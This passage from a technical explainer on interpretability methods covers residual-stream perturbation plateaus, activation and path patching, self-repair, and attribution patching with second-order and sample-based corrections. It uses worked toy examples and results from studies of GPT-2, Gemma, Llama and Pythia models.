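However, rounding could explain part of the reversal. The study used FP16, where the gap between neighbouring numbers is 0.05% to 0.1% of an entry's size, so noise of 0.01% is smaller than the gap for a typical entry. Rounding differences would then add to the disturbance at each layer, making it seem to grow from any starting point. The researchers argue that the smooth change between the two behaviours rules out a numerical artefact, but the effect of rounding would also fade smoothly as the noise gets larger. Repeating the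 0.01% runs with 32-bit numbers would show whether rounding contributes.

The shrinking at 1% is better supported, because it helped with compressing a model. The researchers used it to decide how many weights to remove from each layer. With 70% of the weights removed from LLaMA-2-7B, this correction lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 30.55 to 23.19 for one pruning method, while a random correction raised it to 36.72. The fading of much stronger steering vectors in *Detecting the Disturbance* also fits the idea that later layers absorb large disturbances.

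### Plateaus

Other experiments found that a model hardly responds to a perturbation until the perturbation reaches a certain size, and then responds strongly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the residual stream after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another, and recorded the output. The output stayed nearly constant over wide regions and changed sharply at the boundaries between them. Models with random weights had no such regions. The boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

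Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured where these plateaus end. They rotated the residual stream at one token towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, usually after an early layer of Gemma-2-9B. They then measured how far the residual stream moved near the end of the model. When comparing two directions, they took each plateau to end at the angle where this distance crosses half the maximum response of the less responsive direction.

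They asked whether models treat features, the directions that stand for concepts, differently from other directions. Nobody knows a model's true features, so they used three kinds of candidates. Contrastive directions are average differences in activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for perturbations with large effects. Sparse autoencoder directions come from a network trained to split activations into interpretable parts. The controls were random directions, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) and differences between randomly paired activations.

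For each pair of directions, they compared the two pure directions with mixtures of them. Let α₁ and α₂ be the angles at which the plateau ends for the pure directions, and α the angle for a mixture whose proportions are given by cos θ and sin θ. They fitted the exponent p in

(sin α cos θ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin θ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, mixtures are as effective as pure directions once each axis is scaled by its threshold. If p is larger, a mixture needs a bigger rotation.

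| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The effect is modest. If p = 2.42 and two directions have equal thresholds, sin α has to be about 6% larger for an even mixture than for either direction alone. The contrastive result held in five other models, and p fell towards 2 as the researchers turned the contrastive directions towards random ones. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features, which suggests that imperfect candidate directions lower p.

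Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as a sign of error correction, in which a model suppresses small random interference but stays responsive to its features. They also consider that plateaus could reflect general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to push unusual activations back towards typical ones. A high p alone does not identify a feature, because a preliminary search for directions with high p found some that did not behave like features.

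A single attention head can show both plateaus and a wide linear regime. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the second token's score is 4 below the first's, which gives the second token an attention weight of 0.018. The table shows what happens when a perturbation raises the second token's score.

| Increase in score | Actual change in attention weight | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0019 | 0.0018 |
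| 1 | 0.029 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

For small increases, the response is almost exactly linear. On a graph that runs from 0 to 1, this part of the curve looks flat, and the weight then seems to jump. A plateau can therefore be a linear response with a shallow slope.

The choice of measure can also create an apparent plateau. For small perturbations, cosine distance and KL divergence (a common measure of the difference between two output distributions) grow with the square of the perturbation's size, as C_φ does. Both would look flat near zero even in a linear network. This effect can't explain the main results of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who used ordinary distance and obtained similar exponents with the other two measures.

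The perturbations also differed. Luick changed only the length of a token's vector, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed only its direction. Their rotations were often much larger than Luick's perturbations. A rotation of 20°, enough to steer Gemma-2-9B towards feminine wording, moves the vector by 35% of its length. A strictly linear response would give p = 2 whenever the effects of the two directions are at right angles, so values above 2 suggest the response is no longer linear by the time it reaches the threshold.

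The findings would conflict only if the same perturbation in the same model gave a proportional response up to the size where the plateau ends. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, which would take one sweep of rotation angles, plotted on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 inside the plateau would mean the model responds linearly but weakly there, while a steeper slope would mean the first-order response is close to zero.

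In either case, a weak response to a small perturbation does not show that a component is unimportant. The head in the table barely responds to a small change in score, but a large enough change moves almost all of its attention to the other token.

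## Running activation patching and path patching

In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a component's activation in one run with its value from another run, then measures how much the output changes. This is a large change to the activation, unlike a weak perturbation.

### The three runs

The method needs two prompts of equal length that differ in one relevant detail. The model gives the answer under study on the clean prompt and a different answer on the corrupted prompt.

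1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, this time replacing one component's activation with the stored clean value.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a fraction of the gap between the first two runs:

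effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD, the logit difference, is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The fraction becomes unstable when the gap is small, so *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) dropped every prompt pair with a gap below 0.5.

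In an induction example, the clean prompt is A B C D A, and the correct next token is B. Swapping the first A with C gives the corrupted prompt C B A D A, for which the correct next token is D. LD is the logit of B minus the logit of D. If LD is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, the gap is 8. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Clean value patched into the corrupted run | LD after patching | Effect |
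|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head, all positions | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| Previous-token head, position 2 only | 0 | 0.50 |
| Induction head, position 5 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| A head that raises B and D equally | −4.0 | 0 |
| A head that lowers the logit of the copied token | −4.8 | −0.10 |

The second row shows why the choice of positions matters. After that patch, the vectors at both B and D contain the information that A came before, so the induction head divides its attention between them and the two answers tie.

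The effects of the previous-token head and the induction head sum to 1.55 because both heads belong to the same chain, and restoring either one restores most of the behaviour. Patching effects are therefore not shares of a total. A real experiment would average over many prompt pairs with different tokens.

### Which direction to patch

The experimenter can also put corrupted values into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, and they call putting clean values into the corrupted run denoising. Denoising tests whether a clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the clean value was necessary for it.

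The two directions find different components. Suppose that A and B feed a third component, C, and that only C affects the output.

| Arrangement | Clean values into the corrupted run find | Corrupted values into the clean run find |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | C | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | A, B and C | C |

In the AND case, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. In the OR case, corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works.

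Induction contains an AND because the induction head's query at the second A must match its key at the first B. If the corrupted prompt consists of five unrelated tokens, restoring only the previous-token head has no effect, because the query is still wrong. The swapped prompt above avoids this problem by keeping the last token the same.

Restoring the induction head's output does work with unrelated tokens, because that output was computed from clean inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching in this direction finds a cross-section of the circuit. It can therefore miss everything upstream of the restored component.

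Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third arrangement, in which contributions add up and both directions find all of them. They searched GPT-2 small in both directions and labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, and OR if only denoising did. Removal tests supported the labels. Removing one OR connection hardly changed the output, while removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. The labels depend on the two searches returning similar numbers of connections, because otherwise some additive connections look like AND or OR.

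Most automated searches use only noising. When such a search removes connections one by one, it drops whichever member of an OR pair it tests first as unnecessary, and then has to keep the other. Two runs on the same model can therefore return different circuits if their search orders differ.

Nguyen and colleagues used both directions on five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters to find the heads that choose premises and rules in logic problems. For each kind of decision, patching about 3% of the heads restored most of the clean behaviour in one direction and largely removed it in the other. The heads that read facts and rules from the prompt generally had weaker effects in both directions. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that several heads carry the same information.

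### What to replace the activation with

The replacement value determines what information the patch removes.

| Replacement | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Value from a prompt with swapped tokens | The detail that differs between the prompts | Needs matched prompts of equal length |
| Value from a run with noise added to some token embeddings | Most information about those tokens | Can produce activations unlike any in normal use |
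| Mean over a set of prompts | Whatever varies within the set | Depends on the choice of set |
| Zero | The whole output, including its constant part | Later components may rely on the constant part |

Zhang and Nanda compared token swaps with noise in 2023, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, they restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLPs at a time in GPT-2 XL, using factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with token swaps. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token swaps gave the sharper result.

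Another test used a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had already traced to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Heads called name movers attend to the correct name and copy it. On clean prompts, they gave that name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After a token swap, they did the same with the names reversed, but after noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.

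Restoring the heads that direct the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a token swap (an effect of 1.04), but had an effect of only 0.49 after noise. The noise had evidently disrupted the name movers themselves as well as removing the information about the name.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, found a related difference between noise and token swaps. Given prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", GPT-2 small continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Feeding noise to one head lowered this rate to 82.5%, while feeding that head a different number left the rate almost unchanged at 88.0%. The head probably helps the model recognise that a number is present, whatever the number is. A token swap leaves such heads out of the results, which helps only if the experimenter doesn't want to find them.

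Mean and zero ablation need no corrupted run. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used means over prompts with three unrelated names. This removes the identity of the repeated name but keeps the information that a name appears in that position. Li and Janson (2024) noted in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that researchers had not reached a consensus and were using noise, zeros and other values.

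### Which metric to use

The logit difference does not change when a component raises both answers' logits equally. It also changes roughly in proportion to what components add to the residual stream, while probability does not. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two such heads on the name task, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they measured probability after a token swap. The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Their threshold for detecting a harmful head was a fall of 0.027, and patching this head lowered the probability by only 0.022. The logit difference has no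 such floor, and they detected both heads when they used it.

KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run. It counts a change in either direction as a deviation, so harmful components can't cancel helpful ones. But it is also affected by changes to tokens unrelated to the task.

The logit difference also has a weakness when the experimenter patches into a corrupted run. In the induction example, suppose a patch damages the model so badly that B and D become equally unlikely. LD then rises from −4 to 0, an effect of 0.5. The previous-token patch at position 2 had the same score, but it made both answers likely. The experimenter can distinguish these cases by looking at the two logits separately.

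Zhang and Nanda recommended token swaps and the logit difference. A year later, Heimersheim and Nanda gave broadly the same advice, but added the warning about damaged models and suggested comparing several metrics. Their support is only partly independent, because Nanda co-wrote both papers. Nguyen and colleagues used token swaps and the logit difference in models of up to 30 billion parameters, but did not test the alternatives. Zhang and Nanda only patched clean values into corrupted runs, so they did not establish how much the results depend on the direction of patching.

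### How much to patch at once

An experimenter can patch the residual stream at one position, a whole sublayer, a single head or a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large parts and moving to smaller ones. A good first test of the code is to replace the whole residual stream after some layer with its clean values at every position. The effect must be exactly 1, because all later computation then matches the clean run.

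Patching several layers together can exaggerate how concentrated a behaviour is. When Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL, the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as large as the sums of the single-layer effects. One likely reason is that a joint patch stops corrupted information from re-entering between the layers. A joint patch therefore measures the effect of the whole window rather than that of its middle layer.

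### Path patching

When an experimenter patches a head, every later component that reads its output receives the new value. The result therefore doesn't show which of those components passed the effect on.

Suppose component A carries a signal that produces a logit difference of 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In one model, A affects the output only through B. In another, A contributes 2 directly, and B reads the same signal and adds 1. The table shows how much the logit difference falls when the experimenter puts corrupted values into the clean run.

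| What receives the corrupted value | A acts through B | A acts directly, B boosts it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that reads A | 3 | 3 |
| Everything that reads B | 3 | 1 |
| Only the output, from A | 0 | 2 |
| Only B, from A | 3 | 1 |

Patching A as a component gives an effect of 3 in both models, and patching B has an effect in both. B's smaller effect in the second model suggests that A also affects the output directly, but all of the remaining 2 could instead pass through a component that nobody has patched. Patching the path from A to the output distinguishes these possibilities.

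Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in transformers with the following procedure, where the sender is the head under test and the receiver is the input that it may affect:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and store the activations from both.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted output, holding every other attention head at its clean value.
3. Let the MLPs and normalisation respond to the change, and record what the receiver would get.
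4. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value and letting everything after it respond normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the clean run.

The receiver can be a later head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream to measure the direct effect on the output. In this version, an effect is direct if it doesn't pass through another attention head. If B in the example were an MLP, its contribution would count as part of A's direct effect unless the experimenter also held the MLPs fixed.

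Some versions of path patching let all components between the sender and the receiver respond. Nguyen and colleagues use such a version, and they state that their scores cannot establish direct communication between two heads.

Path patching can help distinguish the two proposed induction circuits, because the previous-token circuit works through the induction head's keys and pointer arithmetic works through its queries. Wang and colleagues tested both routes in GPT-2 small. They found two heads with clear effects through the keys, both of which attend mainly to the previous token, and no head with a significant effect through the queries. This favours the previous-token circuit in that model, but the test used the name task, where the induction heads mark the position of a repeated name. The result may differ for GPT-2-XL on random tokens.

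Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. They give each path its own copy of the input, then feed a different text to every path that should be unimportant under a given hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model's predictions should stay the same. They tested the two-head account of induction on ordinary web text, in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. A hypothesis scored 100% if the loss on every token stayed the same, and 0% if it did no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant.

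| Paths kept as important | Score |
|---|---|
| The two-head account | 28.2% |
| Also allowing other first-layer heads to process the matched tokens | 48.6% |
| Also matching up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also letting one head copy tokens that tend to repeat | 73.5% |

The last addition is not strictly induction. One of the two induction heads also copied earlier tokens that often recur in text, regardless of the tokens before them. So even in a model this small, the simple account leaves out much of what these heads do on ordinary text.

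### Activations that the model would never produce

A patched run combines activations from two sources, and there may be no real prompt that produces that combination. A token swap reduces but doesn't remove this problem, because each activation is normal only by itself. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that models were never trained to respond sensibly to such interventions.

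One symptom is an effect with the wrong sign. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer head helps with the name task by detecting that a name has occurred before. When Zhang and Nanda used noise and measured probability or KL divergence, the head appeared to harm performance. This happened because the noise had largely stopped the head from attending to the earlier copy of the name, as they could see in its attention pattern.

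An experimenter can check for abnormal activations by comparing attention patterns and the norm of the residual stream in the patched run with their values on ordinary prompts. An effect that appears with zero ablation but disappears with a token swap also needs an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that abnormal activations may have caused part of the damage they measured after zeroing heads.

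### Self-repair and backup components

Later components can also compensate for a patch. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they call backup name movers, took over the copying. They suspected that this happened because the model was trained with dropout, which switches off parts of a model at random during training. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in models trained without dropout.

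To measure this self-repair, Rushing and Nanda compare the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what its own output adds to that logit:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair after the removal of individual heads has been found in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, the logit rose after a helpful head was removed.

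Not all of this comes from backup components. Removing a head often shortens the final residual stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. With a logit of 10, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and a 2% increase in scale, the change is

0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31

The scaling alone hid 0.19 of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head mattered most, normalisation made up for about 30% of its direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

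Cancellation can also look like repair. If a later MLP neuron normally cancels 70% of a head's contribution, removing the head also removes that cancellation. The logit then falls by only 30% of the head's direct effect, even though no other component compensates for the loss.

A backup head that is inactive in the clean run is hard to find by patching in either direction. Restoring its clean value recovers almost nothing, and corrupting it does not hurt performance while the main heads work. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by knocking out the main heads and then repeating path patching.

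Rushing and Nanda argue that partial self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and remain detectable. Components near the cutoff may still be wrongly included or excluded. For induction, they report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. If this is correct, ablation results for these heads are easier to trust than those for name movers.

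### Dependence on the prompt pair

Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The induction example used A B C D A and C B A D A. An experimenter could instead change the last token and compare A B C D A with A B C D C. The first four tokens are then the same in both prompts, so the previous-token head has the same output at the positions the induction head matches. Patching it there has no effect, even though induction depends on it.

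Zhang and Nanda had the same problem on the name task. Patching missed most of the three name movers when they changed the second mention of the repeated name, but it found all three with almost every combination of metric and corruption when they changed the first two names instead.

The opposite mistake is to treat circuits found with different prompts as different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on a copying task in five Pythia models, using groups of rare, common and mid-frequency tokens. An automated search based on patching returned different circuits for different groups, but connections found with one group also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

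### What a positive result supports

A positive result shows that this replacement changed this metric on these prompts, but not what the component computes or whether the effect would survive a different replacement. In the invented example, the result supports the claim that restoring the previous-token head's output raised the logit difference from −4 to 2.4 on prompts of that form. To claim that the head passes the previous token's identity to the induction head, the experimenter would also need to path patch into the induction head's keys, examine both heads' attention patterns and test a second kind of prompt pair.

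## Where small-perturbation and patching results agree and part

Luick's measurement and activation patching both change a model's internal state and record the consequences, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Luick's measurement | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the change | One token's vector at the model's input | Any component, at one or more positions |
| Direction | Towards zero, along the token's own vector | Towards the component's value in another run |
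| Size | Usually 5% of the vector | The whole difference between the two runs |
| Reference input | None | Usually a second, matched prompt |
| Readout | The residual stream at every later position and sublayer | One number calculated from the logits |
| Sign | None for C_Δ and C_φ | Positive or negative |
| Resolution | Pairs of tokens, sublayer by sublayer | Single heads, neurons or connections |
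| Extra runs per prompt | One per token | One per patch |

The size of the change determines whether the response is linear, but even in a linear model the two methods can disagree if they change the vector in different directions or use different readouts. Shrinking a token's vector alters the balance between its embedding and the output of the first attention sublayer, while a patch brings in information about a different token. A head may respond to only one of these changes.

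Suppose the logit difference depends only on the first coordinate of the final vector. A disturbance of (0, 1) gives C_Δ = 1 but leaves the logit difference unchanged. Disturbances of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also give C_Δ = 1, but one raises the logit difference and the other lowers it.

### Counting the runs for Gemma-2-2B

For a 128-token sequence, Luick's method takes one ordinary run and 128 perturbed runs, while activation patching takes two ordinary runs plus one for each patch. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 208 heads. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) counts more than 79,000 connections in this model, treating each head's query, key, value and output as separate nodes.

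| Experiment | Runs for one sequence or prompt pair | Runs for 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Luick's measurement at one ε | 129 | 4,128 |
| Patching each head at all positions together | 210 | 6,720 |
| Patching each head and each MLP | 236 | 7,552 |
| Patching each head at each position | 26,626 | 852,032 |
| Patching each connection | More than 79,000 | More than 2.5 million |

Patching whole heads takes only about 1.6 times as much computation as Luick's measurement. The amount of computation becomes a problem when an experimenter wants to separate positions, neurons or connections. The experimenter can then search fewer components or estimate the patches. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) searched fewer components in *Failure by Interference*, which looked for the circuits that seven models use to close parentheses. They patched only the attention heads and kept every MLP in the circuit, because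 patching MLP neurons as well would have taken too much computation.

### Attribution patching

In *Attribution Patching* (2023), Nanda proposed a way to estimate every patch from the same three passes:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Choose the run to patch into, and calculate the gradient of the output metric with respect to every activation in that run. This takes one backward pass.
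3. For each component, multiply the gradient by the difference between its two stored activations, and add up the products.

Let a be the component's activation in the run being patched, a + δ its value in the other run, and M the metric. The true effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

and the estimate is

Δ̂ = g · δ

where g is the gradient of M at a. The estimate therefore combines a local slope, like the one a weak perturbation measures, with the full difference that activation patching uses. It treats the linear regime as if it extended all the way from one run to the other.

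A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four. Patching each head of Gemma-2-2B at each position of a 128-token prompt takes about 6,650 times as much compute. An extension of the method to connections, called edge attribution patching, estimates each connection's effect by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

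The estimate for an attention sublayer equals the sum of the estimates for its heads, which is often not true of real patching effects. Estimates from different layers don't add up this way, because the change in a later head may already include the effect of an earlier one.

Attribution patching can't replace Luick's measurement, despite its speed. A perturbed run shows how every later activation responds to one change, but a backward pass gives the sensitivity of only one number to every earlier activation. Covering the residual stream for 128 tokens at a single depth of Gemma-2-2B would therefore take 294,912 backward passes, one for each number.

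### What the gradient leaves out

The error of the estimate comes from the same Taylor expansion as Luick's scaling laws, continued by one term:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. The term δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes along the path from a to a + δ. If the activation is a single number instead of a vector, the second-order term is ½M″(a)δ².

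The second-order term grows with the square of the step, so its size relative to the linear estimate grows in proportion to the step. Suppose the response to a change of one twentieth of the full patch δ deviates from the linear estimate by 5%. If the second-order term causes the deviation, it reaches 100% at the full patch. A response can therefore pass a strict linearity test at small step sizes and still be almost no use for predicting the effect of a patch.

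Simple functions show the ways in which the estimate fails.

| Function | Change | Gradient estimate | With the second-order term | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(3a) | a from 2 to 0 | −0.00015 | −0.0010 | −1.00 |
| tanh(3a) | a from 0 to 2 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| tanh(10a) | a from 0 to 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| ab | a from 0 to 1, b stays at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | a and b both from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

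At a = 2, tanh(3a) is almost flat, so a small perturbation barely changes the output, although moving a to 0 removes it entirely. If the patch instead moves a from 0 to 2, the small-perturbation estimate changes from almost nothing to 6, while the true effect stays the same size. An attention head that gives nearly all of its attention to one token is saturated in the same way.

By contrast, tanh(10a) is steep at 0 but levels off long before a reaches 1, so the estimate is ten times too large.

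The product ab represents two components that have an effect only together. Both gradients are zero at (0, 0), and patching either component alone also has no effect. The gradient and single patches therefore agree, but both miss the pair, which only a joint patch detects.

Backup heads can also make the methods disagree. They were an anomaly when Nanda tested the approximation on the name task in GPT-2 small. Their responses were strongly nonlinear between the two runs but largely cancelled over the full step. A gradient can therefore reveal a backup head that single patches miss, although the estimate may have the wrong sign. This makes the gradient useful for a first search but misleading as a measure of importance.

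In the same test, the estimates were good for the outputs, queries, keys and values of attention heads, but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Nanda attributes this to normalisation, which makes the effect of a change depend on its size relative to the rest of the stream, so replacing the whole stream is always a large change.

That result bears directly on Luick's measurement, which perturbs a whole residual stream vector. Multiplying the response at ε = 0.05 by 20 would not predict the effect of removing the token, even if every later layer were linear. This is because shrinking the embedding has the same effect on the first MLP's input as enlarging the first attention output by a factor of 1/(1 − ε). The factor is 1.05 at ε = 0.05 and 2 at ε = 0.5, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 1.

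### How large the errors are in language models

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with exact patches in five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main finding concerns the source of the error. Earlier researchers who tried to correct the error had looked for its source at the patched component itself, for example in the curve of a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang compared that local curvature with the curvature of the final output with respect to the same neuron.

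In three model families, the curvature of the final output was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than with no correction. Most of the error therefore arises in the layers after the patched component, as they respond to the changed signal.

Their correction adds the missing term, ½δᵀHδ, calculated through the whole network. The full Hessian H is far too large to store, but the calculation needs only the product Hδ. A program computes this by taking the gradient, taking its dot product with δ, and differentiating the result. The procedure takes about three times as long as attribution patching.

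A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large. The multi-step version divides the path into K equal parts and recomputes the gradient and correction at the start of each. If the curvature changes smoothly, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model completes statements of fact.

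| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

Among the bigger models, the correction helped most in Llama-3.1-8B on the name task, where it reduced the error by 82%. On factual prompts, it left most of the error. In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the patches were too large for a second-order formula.

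To predict which estimates will be wrong, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is reliable, while a score near 1 means the correction could be about as large as the estimate. In the toy cases, tanh(3a) at a = 2 has a score of about 6, which flags the estimate as unreliable. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, though, because it can miss large errors. For tanh(10a) at a = 0, the score is 0 because the second derivative is zero there, even though the estimate is ten times too large.

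In Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with an error above 50%. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. The score still saved work on the name task in GPT-2, where correcting only the estimates that scored above 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

### Averaging gradients and measuring a sample

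Integrated gradients, an older method, needs no second derivatives. It averages the gradient at several points between a and a + δ, then multiplies the average by δ. As the number of points on a smooth path increases, the result approaches the exact effect of the patch. In the two toy cases where the second-order correction failed, using the midpoints of five equal steps gives −0.99 for tanh(3a) moved from 2 to 0, and 0.86 for tanh(10a) moved from 0 to 1.

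Using a separate path for each head takes a lot of compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten points per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days per task. With equal compute, they found no significant difference between integrated gradients and the five-step correction on seven of nine tasks in the smaller models. The correction was better on the other two.

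Neither method removed the error everywhere. Integrated gradients still had an error of 40.57% with ten points on factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, and 18.47% with 35 points on the name task in Pythia-410M. Integrated gradients becomes exact as points are added, so its error should be smaller than this on a smooth path. The paths may bend too sharply for 35 points, or part of the error may come from something other than curvature, such as a numerical difference between the gradient calculation and the exact patches.

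A version that needs less compute moves all components from one run to the other together, so ten points along the path require ten forward and ten backward passes, regardless of the number of heads. If the output is the product ab and (a, b) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), this version assigns ½ to each component, although patching either one alone has no effect. This helps when looking for components that work together, but it is an error when estimating the effects of single patches.

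The same problem can arise in the second-order correction. Zhang and Wang describe calculating this correction for all components at once and then reading off each component's part. Algebraically, each part then includes interactions with other components, and for ab each part is again ½. An experimenter who wants the effects of separate patches needs to calculate Hδ separately for each component, or at least compare some results with exact patches.

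Exact patches can also provide the correction. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observed in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that, on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components exactly, with equal numbers from each range of estimated effects. It then adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. If the errors in the sample are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, the correction is 0.03, and the one large error does not distort it. Guided-AP uses the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

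In Gemma-2-9B, each MLP has 14,336 neurons, and Guided-AP patched 256 of them in each layer tested. Its average error was 17% to 26% lower than that of patching only the components with the largest estimates for the same computing time. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

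These gains mostly concern small effects. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so someone who needs only those can patch the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP also had lower errors than integrated gradients and the second-order corrections in a comparison on Gemma-2-9B. Two of Guided-AP's three developers also developed those corrections, and nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the comparison.

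Carrying corrections over from earlier prompts is riskier. It reduced the error in heads' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. The calibration patches were concentrated on heads with large estimates, which Zhang and colleagues consider a likely cause of the increase.

### When an estimation error changes the circuit

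An error matters for circuit analysis if it changes whether a component is included in the circuit. Head 11 in layer 4 (counting layers from 0) of GPT-2 small is an example. Wang and colleagues identified it as a previous-token head, the type that starts the two-head induction circuit, although Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head. On the name task, exact patching gave it an effect of 0.765 and placed it 7th among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and placed it 27th. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32, so the usual thresholds would have flagged it.

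The rest of the ranking hardly changed. Its rank correlation with the exact results was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after. At a cutoff of 20 heads, attribution patching found 95% of the heads that exact patching ranked highest, and the corrected version found all of them.

The gain was larger on a task where GPT-2 continues phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The five-step correction raised the overlap for the top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. These figures measure agreement with single exact patches, so they don't account for effects that those patches miss. For example, a backup head that exact patching misses would count as a false positive.

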